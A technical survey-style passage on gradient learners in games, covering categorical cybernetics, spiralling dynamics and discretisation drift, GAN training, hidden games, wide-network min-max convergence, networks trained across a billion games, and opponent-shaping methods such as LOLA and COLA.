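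Capucci and colleagues broadened the programme and named it categorical cybernetics. They use parametrised optics, which have an extra connection that lets a controller set the parameters and receive feedback about them. For a neural network, the controller is an optimiser. Gradient ascent and gradient descent fit the framework equally well, as they do in Hedges's translation.

They prove that a parametrised optic together with a selection function always determines an open game of the older kind, and that this construction preserves how games join together, though not every open game arises this way. But in their framework, a player's selection function is a label attached to the game, whereas a learner's optimiser is a working component. Capucci's later version removes this difference by making the players components too.

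Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning in Categorical Cybernetics*, extended the programme to agents that learn from rewards. Such an agent often keeps a value function, which estimates the total future reward from each state. It can update these estimates for a fixed policy, or improve the policy by choosing the action with the highest estimated return. Updating the estimates for a fixed policy amounts to passing the value function backwards through an optic. They found that policy improvement does not have this form, because it has to build a function from actions to estimated returns before argmax can compare them. Reinforcement learning therefore has a similar difference between passing feedback back and comparing every alternative.

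Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto describe several well-known algorithms, including Q-learning and actor-critic methods, in one scheme. They largely set aside whether the algorithms converge, though they cite the standard guarantee for the simplest case, with finitely many states and discounted rewards. They also acknowledge that nobody has proved one of the general properties they expect parametrised processes to have.

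Other results concern composition or the correctness of programs. Ghani proves that when two players act side by side and each one's payoff function has a small error, the combined game has an error of the same size, provided one can always tell whether two strategies are equal. For games played in sequence, he shows only that the approximate equilibria of the whole are also equilibria of the approximated parts, and he doubts that the reverse holds. His theory also requires that the backward pass never magnify differences. Backpropagation through a linear layer multiplies the slope by the layer's weight, so it meets this condition only if the weight lies between −1 and 1.

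Plotkin and Xie prove that running a program in their language gives the same result as its mathematical description, for programs that satisfy a mild restriction. This guarantees that a handler for gradient descent carries out the step its programmer wrote, but not that the step is a good one. To choose a better step, one of their examples calculates the loss under two learning rates and keeps the rate that gives the lower loss.

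How a framework defines equality between learners affects what it can express. *Learners are Almost Free Compact Closed* describes an earlier definition under which all learners with no external input or output are equal. A learner joined to its training data has no external input or output, so this definition would equate a learner that descends its loss with one that climbs it.

The search for a common framework has continued in 2026. In *Universal Decision Learners*, Mahadevan (2026) derives the standard equation for optimal decisions over time from a general construction in category theory, and interprets strategic equilibrium and online learning in the same terms. Mahadevan calls the framework "a semantic comparison language rather than a new numerical solver". *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) describes categorical cybernetics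 as rapidly developing, but presents its own related theory without category theory so that more researchers in control and reinforcement learning can use it.

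## Two neural networks trained against each other

In the network with output pq, both weights had the same loss. Researchers also train pairs of networks with opposed losses, so that one gains whatever the other loses. Two such learners can each make a better response at every step and still move steadily away from the only Nash equilibrium.

### The game xy

The simplest example replaces each network with a single number. One player chooses x and has the loss xy, and the other chooses y and has the loss −xy. At x = y = 0, neither player can change the product by moving alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium, and there is no other. If both players take gradient steps of size η at the same time, then

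x′ = x − ηy and y′ = y + ηx

Squaring and adding gives

x′² + y′² = (1 + η²)(x² + y²)

The players therefore get further from the equilibrium at every step, however small η is. With η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1% a step, and after 100 steps it is 2.7 times its starting value.

Yet each player's step is a better response. With y fixed, the first player's step changes xy by −ηy², and with x fixed, the second player's step changes it by +ηx². From x = y = 1 with η = 0.1, the first player's step alone would lower xy to 0.9, the second's alone would raise it to 1.1, and both together bring it to 0.99. Each player's loss is linear in that player's own strategy, so its curvature is zero and the step-size condition for a better response holds for every η.

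Zinkevich's regret theorem does not rule this out, because it assumes a bounded set of strategies and shrinking steps.

If the players instead take turns, the second player uses the new value of x to set y′ = y + ηx′. The quantity x² + y² − ηxy then stays constant, so for η below 2 the players move around the equilibrium on an ellipse and never reach it. As the step size η approaches zero, the ellipse approaches a circle.

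### Discretisation drift

Much of the theory of such games studies the continuous flow, and *On discretisation drift and smoothness regularisation in neural network training* (2023) points to the resulting gap between theory and practice. Rosca, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Discretization Drift in Two-Player Games*, narrowed this gap by extending Barrett and Dherin's backward error analysis to two players. For a zero-sum game with simultaneous steps of equal size, player i follows the flow of a modified loss:

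L̃ᵢ = Lᵢ + (η/4)‖∇ᵢLᵢ‖² − (η/4)‖∇ⱼLⱼ‖²

where j is the other player and each gradient is with respect to that player's own parameters. The middle term is the penalty on steep slopes that Barrett and Dherin found for a single learner. The last term is new, and it pushes each player towards places where the opponent's slope is steep.

In the game xy, the first player's modified loss is xy + (η/4)y² − (η/4)x². The last term pushes x away from zero, and the same happens to y. For η = 0.1, the modified flow multiplies the squared distance from the origin by e^(η²), or about 1.01005, in the time of one step, while the actual step multiplies it by 1.01.

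Rosca and colleagues show that this drift can make a stable equilibrium unstable. For example, adding a small penalty to each loss gives 0.02x² + xy for the first player and 0.02y² − xy for the second. The continuous flow now spirals in to x = y = 0. Simultaneous steps of size η multiply the squared distance from that point by (1 − 0.04η)² + η², which is about 0.9985 for η = 0.05 but 1.002 for η = 0.1. The pair spirals outward for any step size above about 0.08. Each player's loss has a curvature of only 0.04 in that player's own variable, so with the other player held fixed, either could use a step size of almost 50 and still improve at every step. Testing step sizes for one learner at a time would therefore not reveal the instability.

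With η = 0.1 and alternating steps, the same players converge, and the distance shrinks by about 0.4% a step on average. In the modified losses, alternating reverses the sign of the second player's drift, which now pushes that player towards regions where the first player's gradient is small.

When the two players share a loss, alternating updates have the opposite effect. Rosca and colleagues split a network for MNIST digits into two halves and updated them in turn. The second half's modified loss then contains a term that favours steep slopes for the first half, and training was less stable than with simultaneous updates. Dividing a network's weights among players therefore leaves its updates unchanged only if all the players update simultaneously.

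The modified losses are corrected utilities of the same kind as Barrett and Dherin's, but they have further weaknesses. If the step sizes differ, the modified game is not zero-sum even when the original is. In games that are not zero-sum, there may be no modified loss, only a corrected velocity. Like the single-learner version, the analysis applies only to fairly small steps.

### Generative adversarial networks

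The best-known networks with opposed losses are generative adversarial networks, or GANs, which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. A generator G turns random numbers z into fake data, such as images. A discriminator D receives real and fake images and returns the probability D(x) that image x is real. The discriminator raises, and the generator lowers,

E = average of log D(x) over real images + average of log(1 − D(G(z))) over fake ones

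A toy version shows the link with xy. In it, all the real data equal 0, the generator always outputs the number θ, and the discriminator gives an input x the score φx. The only equilibrium is θ = φ = 0. Near it, simultaneous steps of size η multiply θ² + φ² by about 1 + η²/4, while the continuous flow leaves θ² + φ² unchanged. Rosca and colleagues show that the modified losses account for the difference. They also show that the learners converge if each one's loss contains a large enough penalty on the other's squared gradient. Its coefficient has to exceed η/4.

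They then trained image GANs with millions of parameters on CIFAR-10, using plain stochastic gradient descent. They measured quality with the Inception Score, which uses an image classifier to rate how recognisable and varied the images are. Simultaneous updates did substantially worse than alternating ones. An integrator that follows the continuous flow much more closely also outperformed simultaneous updates, which suggests that the drift itself was harmful. When the researchers added penalties that cancelled only the terms favouring steep slopes for the opponent, simultaneous training reached the same peak score as Adam, though it needed more iterations and its results varied more between random seeds. The curves show the best 10% of runs from a search over step sizes, and the improvement is not guaranteed for any particular step size.

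The effect was also much weaker with the generator loss that Goodfellow and colleagues recommended for practice, −log D(G(z)) instead of log(1 − D(G(z))). With this replacement, it made little difference whether the two networks updated together or in turn. For any one fake image, both losses fall as D rises, so they rank the generator's possible outputs identically. But when the discriminator gives a fake a 0.01 probability of being real, the slope in D is about −1 for the original loss and −100 for the replacement.

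We can't tell from any of these scores whether a trained GAN is at an equilibrium. There may be no equilibrium in the space of weights, because the losses are not convex. In *GANGs*, Oliehoek, van der Pol and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem by noting that computers store weights with finite precision, so each player has a finite, though enormous, number of strategies. A finite game always has a Nash equilibrium if the players can randomise, in this case over whole networks. Randomising also removes bad local equilibria, because if any other network would do better, a player can raise its utility by shifting a little probability to it.

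Nobody can search all those networks, so Oliehoek and colleagues proposed a weaker standard, the resource-bounded Nash equilibrium. Each player searches once for a better strategy, and the players are at equilibrium if neither finds one. If the searches always come within ε of a best response, neither player can gain more than ε by deviating. But if the searches are poor, almost any pair of networks could count as an equilibrium.

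Berard and colleagues (2020) presented evidence that ordinary GAN training can settle at stable points that are not even local Nash equilibria. This also happened in the earlier game with losses −½x² + 2xy and y² − 2xy, where the second player's responses keep the first at a maximum of its own loss. Stable training is therefore weak evidence that both networks are maximising their utilities, even locally.

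### Hidden games

One response to these difficulties is to look at what the networks do instead of at their weights. Two networks might play rock-paper-scissors, for instance, each with thousands of weights but only three output probabilities. The game is simple in terms of those probabilities and complicated in terms of the weights. Sakos, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting Hidden Structures in Non-Convex Games for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, define a hidden game as one in which every player's loss has the form

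Lᵢ(θ) = fᵢ(χ₁(θ₁), …, χₙ(θₙ))

Here χᵢ maps player i's parameters to a latent strategy, the behaviour the network produces, and fᵢ is the loss as a function of all players' behaviour. Each player still controls only its parameters.

Gradient learners can fail to reach an equilibrium even when the hidden game is simple. Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, Flokas and Piliouras (2019) studied hidden games whose latent loss is bilinear, meaning linear in each player's latent strategy, as in xy. They found that gradient learners can cycle, diverge or stop at points that are not equilibria of the hidden game.

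Suppose the first player's latent strategy is p = θ³ − 3θ and the second chooses q directly. Their losses are

½(p − 3)² + (p − 3)q and ½q² − (p − 3)q

The only equilibrium of the hidden game is p = 3 and q = 0, which the first player can reach with θ at about 2.1. But gradient descent can also end at θ = −1 and q = −1, where p = 2. Raising p would lower the first player's loss, but p has a local maximum at θ = −1, so every small change in θ lowers p. Gradient descent returns both players to this point after any small disturbance.

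Sakos and colleagues exclude such traps by assuming that a player can always move its latent strategy in any direction by slightly changing its parameters. They also correct for a distortion that remains. If p = χ(θ), the slope of the loss in θ is χ′(θ) times its slope in p, and a small change in θ changes p by χ′(θ) times as much. The latent strategy p therefore moves down its own slope at a speed proportional to χ′(θ)². For the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability, this factor is 0.0625 at θ = 0 and about 0.0003 at θ = 4. For the same slope in p, a player at θ = 4 moves about 200 times more slowly than one at θ = 0.

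In one dimension, dividing the gradient by χ′(θ)² solves the problem. The latent strategy then follows the gradient flow of the hidden game, as if the player controlled the strategy directly. Earlier work covered this case in continuous time. Sakos and colleagues extended it to any number of players, to networks where each parameter affects several outputs, and to discrete steps with noisy gradients. They call the method preconditioned hidden gradient descent.

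Their guarantees depend on how the slopes of the hidden game change. Write g(x) for the list of every player's latent slope at the joint latent strategy x. The game is monotone if

⟨g(x′) − g(x), x′ − x⟩ ≥ 0 for all x and x′

and strongly monotone if the left side is at least μ‖x′ − x‖² for some positive μ. With noisy gradients, in a strongly monotone game, the actual strategies converge at a rate of 1/t after t steps, and with exact gradients the rate is geometric. In a game that is only monotone, the guarantee covers an average of the strategies, at a rate of 1/√t. The game xy falls in this weaker class, since the left side is always zero. With latent strategies that equal the parameters, the method is plain gradient play, and we have already seen it spiral outward with a fixed step size.

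The preconditioned step also gives the moving-cost identity a more natural interpretation. The step exactly maximises the linearised utility minus (χ′(θ)Δ)²/(2η), where Δ is the change in θ. To first order, χ′(θ)Δ is the change in the player's behaviour, so the moving cost penalises changes in behaviour rather than changes in weights. This cost still exists only in the model, but it no longer depends on how the network stores its behaviour. Computing it requires knowing how every parameter affects every output, which takes a lot of computation for large networks.

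### Convergence for wide two-layer networks

Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025), in *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, prove that ordinary gradient steps are sometimes enough. Their motivating examples range from GANs to debates between language models, but the theorem covers a narrower case. There are two networks, F and G, each with one hidden layer. The first lowers, and the second raises,

I₁(F) + I₂(F, G) − I₃(G)

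where I₁ and I₃ are smooth and strongly convex in the networks' outputs, and I₂ is bilinear in them. A strongly convex function curves upward by at least some fixed amount μ in every direction. The networks update in turn, starting from random Gaussian weights of limited size. If they are wide enough, then with high probability they converge exponentially fast to a Nash equilibrium, a global one and not just a local one.

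The proof first shows that low slopes mean low losses. Let J be the matrix that gives the effect of each parameter on each output, and let σ be its smallest singular value, which measures how strongly the parameters can move the outputs in the direction where they have the least influence. The slope of the loss in the parameters is at least σ times as long as its slope in the outputs. Together with strong convexity, this gives

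‖∇L‖² ≥ 2μσ²(L − L*)

where L* is the lowest loss the player could reach while the opponent stays fixed. This is a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, and it lets a player have zero slope only at a best response. If it holds for both players, every critical point of the game is a Nash equilibrium. In the network with output pq, σ is √(p² + q²), which is zero at p = q = 0, so the condition does not exclude the bad critical point there.

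Training could still take the networks to a place where σ is close to zero. Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis rule this out in three steps:

- A wide network with random weights starts with σ well above zero, and σ stays at a safe level within some distance R of the starting point.
- The lengths of successive steps shrink geometrically, so the whole path can be no longer than a constant times √P₀, where P₀ measures how far the players start from equilibrium in terms of their losses.
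- If the networks are wide enough and their initial weights small enough, this bound is less than R, so training never leaves the safe region.

They point out that the argument implies the networks start somewhat close to equilibrium. The theorem therefore doesn't describe two learners that reach an equilibrium from far away.

The width it requires is also very large. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, each hidden layer needs μ²n³/d units, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of inputs. For MNIST, which has 60,000 images with 784 inputs each, that is about 280 billion units if μ = 1 and we ignore the other factors. The comparable requirement for training a single network grows only in proportion to n. The extra width is needed because the result allows more general losses than squared error, and these give weaker control over the path.

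The underlying convergence result uses very unequal step sizes for the two networks. If the curvature limit is 1 and the Polyak–Łojasiewicz constants are 0.1, the maximising network has a step size of 1 and the minimising network has a step size of 1/1,800. The maximising network can therefore come close to a best response while its opponent has barely changed, though neither update rule includes a prediction of the other network's next move.

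Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis consider random Gaussian weights close to standard methods. They also consider alternating updates a mild assumption, although practitioners more often let one network take many steps for each step of the other. They see architecture as the main gap between their assumptions and common practice, since practical networks are usually deep, with layers of fixed width, and may not be fully connected. The theorem also excludes rectifiers, though it allows smooth substitutes.

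The assumption of strongly convex losses may matter just as much. It excludes xy and every other purely bilinear game. A designer can add penalties to make such a game satisfy the assumption, but the penalties change the equilibrium. For example, the loss (x − 1)(y − 1) has its equilibrium at x = y = 1, and adding 0.05x² for the minimiser and subtracting 0.05y² for the maximiser moves it to about x = 1.09 and y = 0.89. Image GANs also fall outside the theorem because its coupling term multiplies outputs that the two networks compute from fixed data, whereas a GAN's discriminator takes the generator's output as its input.

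Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis have a companion result in which the players choose the networks' inputs, as an attacker does when looking for an image that fools a classifier. The inputs are the strategies, and the weights, fixed at random values, are part of the rules of the game. If the latent game is bilinear with a small quadratic penalty, alternating steps again converge to an approximate equilibrium with high probability. The number of hidden units must be at least 256 times the number of inputs or outputs, whichever is larger, a much weaker requirement than the cubic condition.

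### Networks trained on a billion games

The learners described so far each train on one game. In *Deep Learning Across Games*, Condorelli and Furlan (2025) instead trained two networks on about a billion random games and expected no game to occur twice. In each game, two players choose from the same small number of actions, and two tables give their payoffs. Both networks take both tables as input, and one returns a mixed strategy for the row player while the other returns one for the column player. The networks had eight hidden layers, each with 256 units for games with two actions per player and 512 units for games with three.

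Each network's loss was its squared regret. Regret is calculated for a single game, not a whole run, as the payoff of the network's best action against the opponent's mixed strategy minus the payoff the network got. The gradient of squared regret is the gradient of the negative payoff multiplied by twice the regret, so each step goes in the direction that increases the network's payoff but gets smaller as the regret shrinks.

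Condorelli and Furlan chose this loss because training directly on payoffs did not converge. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Let x and y be the players' probabilities of heads minus their probabilities of tails, so that each lies between −1 and 1. The payoffs are xy and −xy, and if the players climb their payoffs with infinitely small steps, they circle the equilibrium as before. If they descend squared regret instead, they follow

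dx/dt = 2(|y| − xy)y and dy/dt = −2(|x| + xy)x

Along this flow, |x|³ + |y|³ changes at the rate −6x²y²(|x| + |y|), so the players spiral in to x = y = 0. Against any fixed opponent, squared regret and payoff rank a player's mixed strategies identically, so the two games have the same Nash equilibria. However, gradient learners converge to an equilibrium only in the squared-regret game. The change of utility therefore has a stronger effect here than the earlier change from −L to −L², which affected only the length of a single learner's steps.

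After training, the researchers tested the networks on 131,072 new games. For each game they recorded the larger of the two players' regrets, as a share of that player's range of payoffs. The table gives the average, first over all games and then over games with no pure-strategy equilibrium, where at least one player has to randomise.

| Actions per player | Random play, all games | Trained, all games | Random play, no pure equilibrium | Trained, no pure equilibrium |
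|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.259 | 0.001 | 0.154 | 0.007 |
| 3 | 0.213 | 0.012 | 0.188 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.05 |

With two actions, the trained networks were within 0.016 of equilibrium in 99% of games. With three actions, they were within 0.144 in 99% of games, so a small share still went badly. The networks for four and five actions were larger and trained on four times as many games. The networks improved quickly at first and then very slowly. The three-action networks had taken 8.4 million training steps and, by extrapolation, would need about 55 billion more to match the two-action ones.

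No theorem predicts this success. A pair of networks that played a Nash equilibrium in every game would be at a resting point of training, but training may have other resting points and is not guaranteed to reach this one.

### Which equilibrium the networks choose

Some games have several equilibria. Suppose two hunters each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. A hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does. A stag is worth 4 to each if both hunt it, but a hunter who tries alone gets 0. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are equilibria. A hunter who deviates from the stag equilibrium loses 1, while one who deviates from the hare equilibrium loses 3. The risk-dominant equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating. Here it is the hare equilibrium, whose product is 9, compared with 1 for the stag equilibrium. Condorelli and Furlan write that the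 risk-dominant equilibrium minimises this product, which reverses the standard definition.

The networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in 99% of the two-action games with several equilibria. Even when another equilibrium was better for both players, they chose the risk-dominant one in about 98% of cases. A likely reason is that untrained networks play almost at random. In the stag hunt, hunting stag with a partner who plays at random earns 2 on average, while hunting hare earns 3, so early training moves both networks towards hare. Once both hunt hare, neither can earn more by switching alone, although both would earn more if they switched together.

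With three actions, the networks chose the risk-dominant equilibrium in only 76% of such games, and in 65% when a different equilibrium was better for both networks. Condorelli and Furlan have no complete account of how the networks choose in these larger games. The choice does seem systematic, since it changed little when they swapped the players' roles, reordered the actions or added actions that no player should ever use.

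### Unfamiliar games and noisier feedback

To see whether the networks had learned a general method, the researchers tested them on games unlike those in training. When they stretched and shifted the payoffs of the two-action games, average regret rose only from 0.001 to 0.005. They also trained new networks on a quarter of all two-action games and tested them on the rest. Regret was 0.007 when that quarter included every kind of strategic situation, and 0.036 when it left out all games in which the column player's first action was dominant and half of the games with several equilibria or only a mixed equilibrium.

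A third selection of training games left out those where either player's first action was dominant, and most of those with several equilibria or only a mixed one. Regret then averaged 0.206, not much better than random play. In games with only a mixed equilibrium it was 0.513, more than three times the regret of random play on the full test set. The networks therefore generalise well to new payoffs but poorly to kinds of strategic situation that are mostly missing from their training.

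The results also depend on what information each network receives about its opponent during training. In the main experiments, the loss uses the opponent's exact probabilities, which a real opponent would rarely reveal. When the loss instead used one action sampled from those probabilities, average regret in games without a pure equilibrium rose from about 0.01 to 0.06.

Squaring causes this failure. Suppose a player chooses heads or tails, and the opponent plays action A with probability 0.2 and B with probability 0.8. Heads earns 4 against A and 0 against B, while tails earns 0 against A and 1 against B. Both choices earn 0.8 on average, so the player is indifferent. But if it plays heads with probability p, its expected squared regret is

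0.2 × 16(1 − p)² + 0.8p²

which is lowest at p = 0.8. The learner moves towards this value even though it earns nothing by doing so, and the equilibrium may require a different p. Using plain regret instead removes this bias but brings back the failure to converge. In games without a pure equilibrium, regret then settled at about 0.18, worse than random play. Under noisy feedback, neither loss worked well for mixed strategies, though the networks still learned to play pure equilibria.

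The networks also need each other's payoffs as input. When they received only their own, they learned to choose the action with the highest expected payoff against an opponent that plays at random.

After training, each network is a fixed function from payoff tables to mixed strategies. It can play its part of a near-equilibrium in a game it has never seen, without further gradient steps. Its strategy is much closer to a best response than anything the individual updates achieve, but only against the network it trained with or one that plays the same way. In the stag game, a trained network that chooses the hare will keep choosing it against a person who always hunts the stag, and earn 3 instead of 4.

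## A learner facing an opponent that anticipates its updates

When two networks train against each other, each computes its gradient as if the other's parameters were fixed. A player that takes this into account can choose its moves for their effect on the other's next update. A learner that follows only its current gradient may then do badly, even if each update was an improvement when the learner made it.

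### Splitting ten dollars

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to divide some money, and a responder accepts or rejects the split. Rejection leaves both with nothing. Hutter (2021), in *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents*, studied a version with ten dollars and two possible offers: a fair one of 5 each, and an unfair one that gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2. The responder always accepts the fair offer. Let p be the probability that the proposer is fair, and a the probability that the responder accepts an unfair offer. The expected payoffs are

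proposer: 5p + 8(1 − p)a

responder: 5p + 2(1 − p)a

Each player has one parameter, which a sigmoid turns into p or a. The slopes of the payoffs in those parameters are

proposer: (5 − 8a)p(1 − p)

responder: 2(1 − p)a(1 − a)

The responder's slope is always positive, because two dollars are better than none. The proposer becomes fairer while a is below 5/8 and less fair once a is above it. Since a keeps rising, two gradient learners with small steps eventually reach unfair offers that the responder accepts, wherever they start.

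A responder that accepted 60% of unfair offers and never changed would do better. An unfair offer would then earn the proposer 4.80 on average, less than the 5 from a fair one, so the proposer would learn to make fair offers by following its gradient, and the responder would get 5. The responder cannot find this policy by following its own gradient, which is computed with p held fixed. The next table shows what that gradient leaves out when p = 0.5 and the proposer is about to take a gradient step of size 1.

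| Probability of accepting | Responder's payoff now | Payoff after the proposer's step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.27 | 2.77 | 3.53 |
| 0.50 | 3.00 | 3.25 |
| 0.73 | 3.23 | 3.04 |

### Differentiating through the opponent's step

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, designed a learner that takes the last column into account. Their method, LOLA for short, replaces the utility V₁(θ₁, θ₂) with

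V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + η∇₂V₂(θ₁, θ₂))

This is the learner's payoff after the opponent's next gradient step. The look-ahead rate η is the step size that the learner assumes for the opponent. The predicted step depends on θ₁, so the learner can change it by changing its own parameters. With one parameter each, this adds a term to the learner's gradient:

η · ∂V₁/∂θ₂ · ∂²V₂/∂θ₁∂θ₂

The first derivative measures how much the opponent's parameter affects the learner's payoff, and the second measures how the learner's parameter changes the opponent's slope. In an older method by Zhang and Lesser, the learner predicts the opponent's step and responds to it, but does not try to influence it.

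For the responder at p = a = 0.5, the ordinary slope is 0.25. The two derivatives in the extra term are 1 and −0.5, so the total is 0.25 − 0.5η. If η is above 0.5, the responder moves towards rejecting unfair offers. More generally, its slope is negative wherever

4η(5 − 2a)p²(1 − p) > 1

This never happens if η is below about 0.34. With η = 1 and a = 0.5, it happens when p is between about 0.30 and 0.93. The threat therefore fades once the proposer is almost always fair, and the responder drifts back towards accepting.

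Foerster and colleagues' main test was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 0 and the other player gets −3. A policy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Over 50 runs, pairs of ordinary gradient learners mostly learned to defect and averaged −1.98 a round. Pairs of LOLA learners averaged −1.06, and their policies matched tit-for-tat (cooperate first, then copy the other player's last move) 81% of the time, compared with 20.8% for the ordinary learners.

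Foerster and colleagues also paired learners that used different methods, including a second-order version of LOLA that assumes its opponent uses LOLA. Each table entry is the average payoff of the learner in the left column.

| | Against ordinary | Against LOLA | Against second-order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | −1.99 | −1.54 | −1.46 |
| LOLA | −1.28 | −1.04 | −1.14 |
| Second-order | −1.46 | −1.17 | not given |

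LOLA does better than ordinary gradient ascent whether the opponent uses gradient ascent or LOLA, and the second-order version gains nothing against LOLA. This suggests that, among these methods and in this game, learners have no incentive to keep adding levels of prediction. The researchers left open whether an opponent that searched more widely could exploit LOLA.

The extra term also helps in the game xy, where ordinary learners spiral away from the equilibrium. If both players use LOLA with a step size and look-ahead rate of 0.1, their squared distance from the equilibrium shrinks by about 1% with each step.

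In its basic form, LOLA needs the opponent's exact parameters and second derivatives of the opponent's payoff. Foerster and colleagues tested a version that estimates the parameters from the opponent's behaviour. They used a grid game in which a red agent and a blue agent collect red and blue coins, and the red agent loses two points when the blue agent takes a red coin, and vice versa. LOLA agents took coins of their own colour about 80% of the time with exact parameters and about 60% with estimated ones. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

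### When both learners look ahead

Two LOLA learners are each wrong about the other, because each assumes that its opponent takes ordinary gradient steps. In the prisoner's dilemma this does no harm, but in the tandem game it does. The players choose numbers x and y and receive

−(x + y)² + 2x and −(x + y)² + 2y

Ordinary gradient learners stop where x + y = 1, with a joint payoff of 0. According to Hutter's formula, LOLA learners with a look-ahead rate of 0.1 stop where x + y is about 1.31, with a joint payoff of about −0.82. Each raises its own number because its update rule predicts that the other will lower its number to compensate, but neither does.

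Researchers had suspected that the false assumption caused this. To test the idea, Willi, Letcher and colleagues (2022), in *COLA*, defined a pair of update rules as consistent when each is the correct look-ahead step given the other. One could look for such a pair by assuming that the opponent uses LOLA, then second-order LOLA, and so on, but this may not converge. In the tandem game with a look-ahead rate of 1, starting from x = y = 0, the successive steps are 2, 6, 14 and 30. COLA instead trains two neural networks to output updates that satisfy both consistency conditions at once.

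Consistency did not solve the problem. Willi and colleagues proved that players using consistent update rules in the tandem game can still move away from every point where ordinary learners would stably settle. The overreaching seems to come from shaping itself, since each player tries to steer the other without allowing for being steered. Consistency did help in the ultimatum game, where only COLA reliably reached fair offers at high look-ahead rates. At low rates, every method they tried ended with unfair offers, which fits the threshold calculated above.

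Another remedy is stable opponent shaping, which *LOQA* (2024) describes as an interpolation between LOLA and a version that only anticipates the opponent's update. In the tandem game, it keeps the resting points at x + y = 1. However, Hutter found that a LOLA learner exploits a learner using stable opponent shaping in this game, although two learners using stable opponent shaping do better than two LOLA learners. Choosing between the two methods is therefore a prisoner's dilemma.

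In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 30 if both swerve and −30 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 40. In Hutter's experiments, LOLA learners with a look-ahead rate of 3 averaged 33.0 against LOLA learners with a rate of 1, which averaged 9.8. When both used high rates and a first-order approximation of the look-ahead, they could crash, because each computed its updates as if going straight would make the other swerve.

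### Players that can read each other's parameters

LOLA adds foresight to the learner. Todorov, ten Napel and Müller (2026), in *Parametric Open Source Games*, instead changed the game, so that a player's behaviour depends directly on the other player's parameters. In their simplest model, player i cooperates with probability

pᵢ = σ(θᵢ + γθⱼ)

where σ is the sigmoid, θⱼ is the other player's parameter, and γ measures how strongly each player responds to the other. Both parameters lie between −B and B. The learners use plain gradient ascent.

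With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs above, player 1 earns −2 − p₁ + 2p₂. Raising θ₁ increases p₁, which costs the player something, but it also increases p₂, which is worth twice as much. At θ₁ = θ₂ = 0 the slope is (2γ − 1)/4, so selfish learners move towards cooperation when γ is above 0.5. Todorov and colleagues give the threshold for any symmetric game with two actions:

γ* = (T + P − R − S)/(R + T − P − S)

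R is the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, T for defecting alone and S for cooperating alone. The denominator must be positive. In simulations of four standard games, cooperation emerged close to the predicted values.

In this model, the opponent reacts immediately and its reaction is part of the payoff function, so an ordinary gradient accounts for it even though no learner looks ahead.

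The threshold determines only the direction of learning near zero, and cooperation above the threshold need not be an equilibrium. For example, with γ = 0.6 and B = 5, both players climb from zero towards θ = 5 and earn about −1 each. If one player jumped to −5, it would cooperate only 12% of the time while the other still cooperated 88% of the time, and the deviator's payoff would rise to about −0.36. Gradient learners keep cooperating here because a small change in θ lowers their payoff and they never try a large one. At γ = 1 the two probabilities are always equal, so neither player gains by deviating. Todorov and colleagues recommend checking for profitable deviations directly, by holding the opponent at the boundary and comparing the player's payoffs over its whole range of parameters.

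The model also assumes that a player cannot stop responding to its opponent. In a neural version that trained the response itself, learners that started above the threshold reached cooperation, but those that started with no response to either parameter did not reliably do so. Hutter found something similar in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma where players could predict each other's moves and learn how far to act on the predictions. Ordinary learners that started by mirroring their opponent almost perfectly began to cooperate less after a few hundred steps. Against a player that nearly always mirrors, unconditional cooperation scores slightly higher than mirroring. Each learner therefore relied less on its prediction, which weakened the other's reason to cooperate. LOLA learners kept cooperating for the full 1,000 steps.

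Todorov and colleagues acknowledge that full access to an opponent's parameters is an idealisation and that they studied only symmetric, two-player, single-round games.

### Planning against a no-regret learner

LOLA looks one update ahead, but an opponent could plan over the whole run of play. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) asked how much such a planner can earn against a learner whose average regret tends to zero. Their benchmark is the Stackelberg value, which is the most the planner could earn in a single round by announcing a strategy, possibly randomised, to which the other player best-responds.

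A planner can provably earn almost the Stackelberg value per round against any no-regret learner, as long as the learner has no weakly dominated action, meaning one that some alternative always matches or beats. If the proposer in the ultimatum game is learning, the responder can earn almost 5 a round by committing to reject often enough. The result does not cover a learning responder, because rejecting an unfair offer is weakly dominated. In that case, the responder's gradient always favours accepting, so a proposer who is always unfair ends up with 8.

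*Is Learning in Games Good for the Learners?* (2023) shows that the planner must play exponentially many rounds against some no-regret learners before it comes close to the Stackelberg value.

Some learners can lose more than this. A mean-based learner almost always plays an action whose total payoff so far is close to the highest. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) lists online gradient descent as a mean-based method. Deng and colleagues constructed a game in which such learners are vulnerable. The version below replaces one small payoff with 0.1. Each cell gives the planner's payoff and then the learner's.

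| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Bottom | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The Stackelberg value is 0. The planner wants the learner to play Right against Bottom, but if the planner announces that it will play Bottom with probability above one half, the learner prefers Middle.

Suppose the planner plays Top for 500 rounds and Bottom for 500, and the learner always picks the action with the highest total payoff so far. During the first half, the learner plays Left and earns 50. It keeps playing Left for 50 rounds after the switch, until Left's total falls to 0. Middle's total is then −450, after 500 losses and 50 gains, so the learner moves to Right, whose total is 0, and stays there for the remaining 450 rounds. The planner earns 900, or 0.9 a round.

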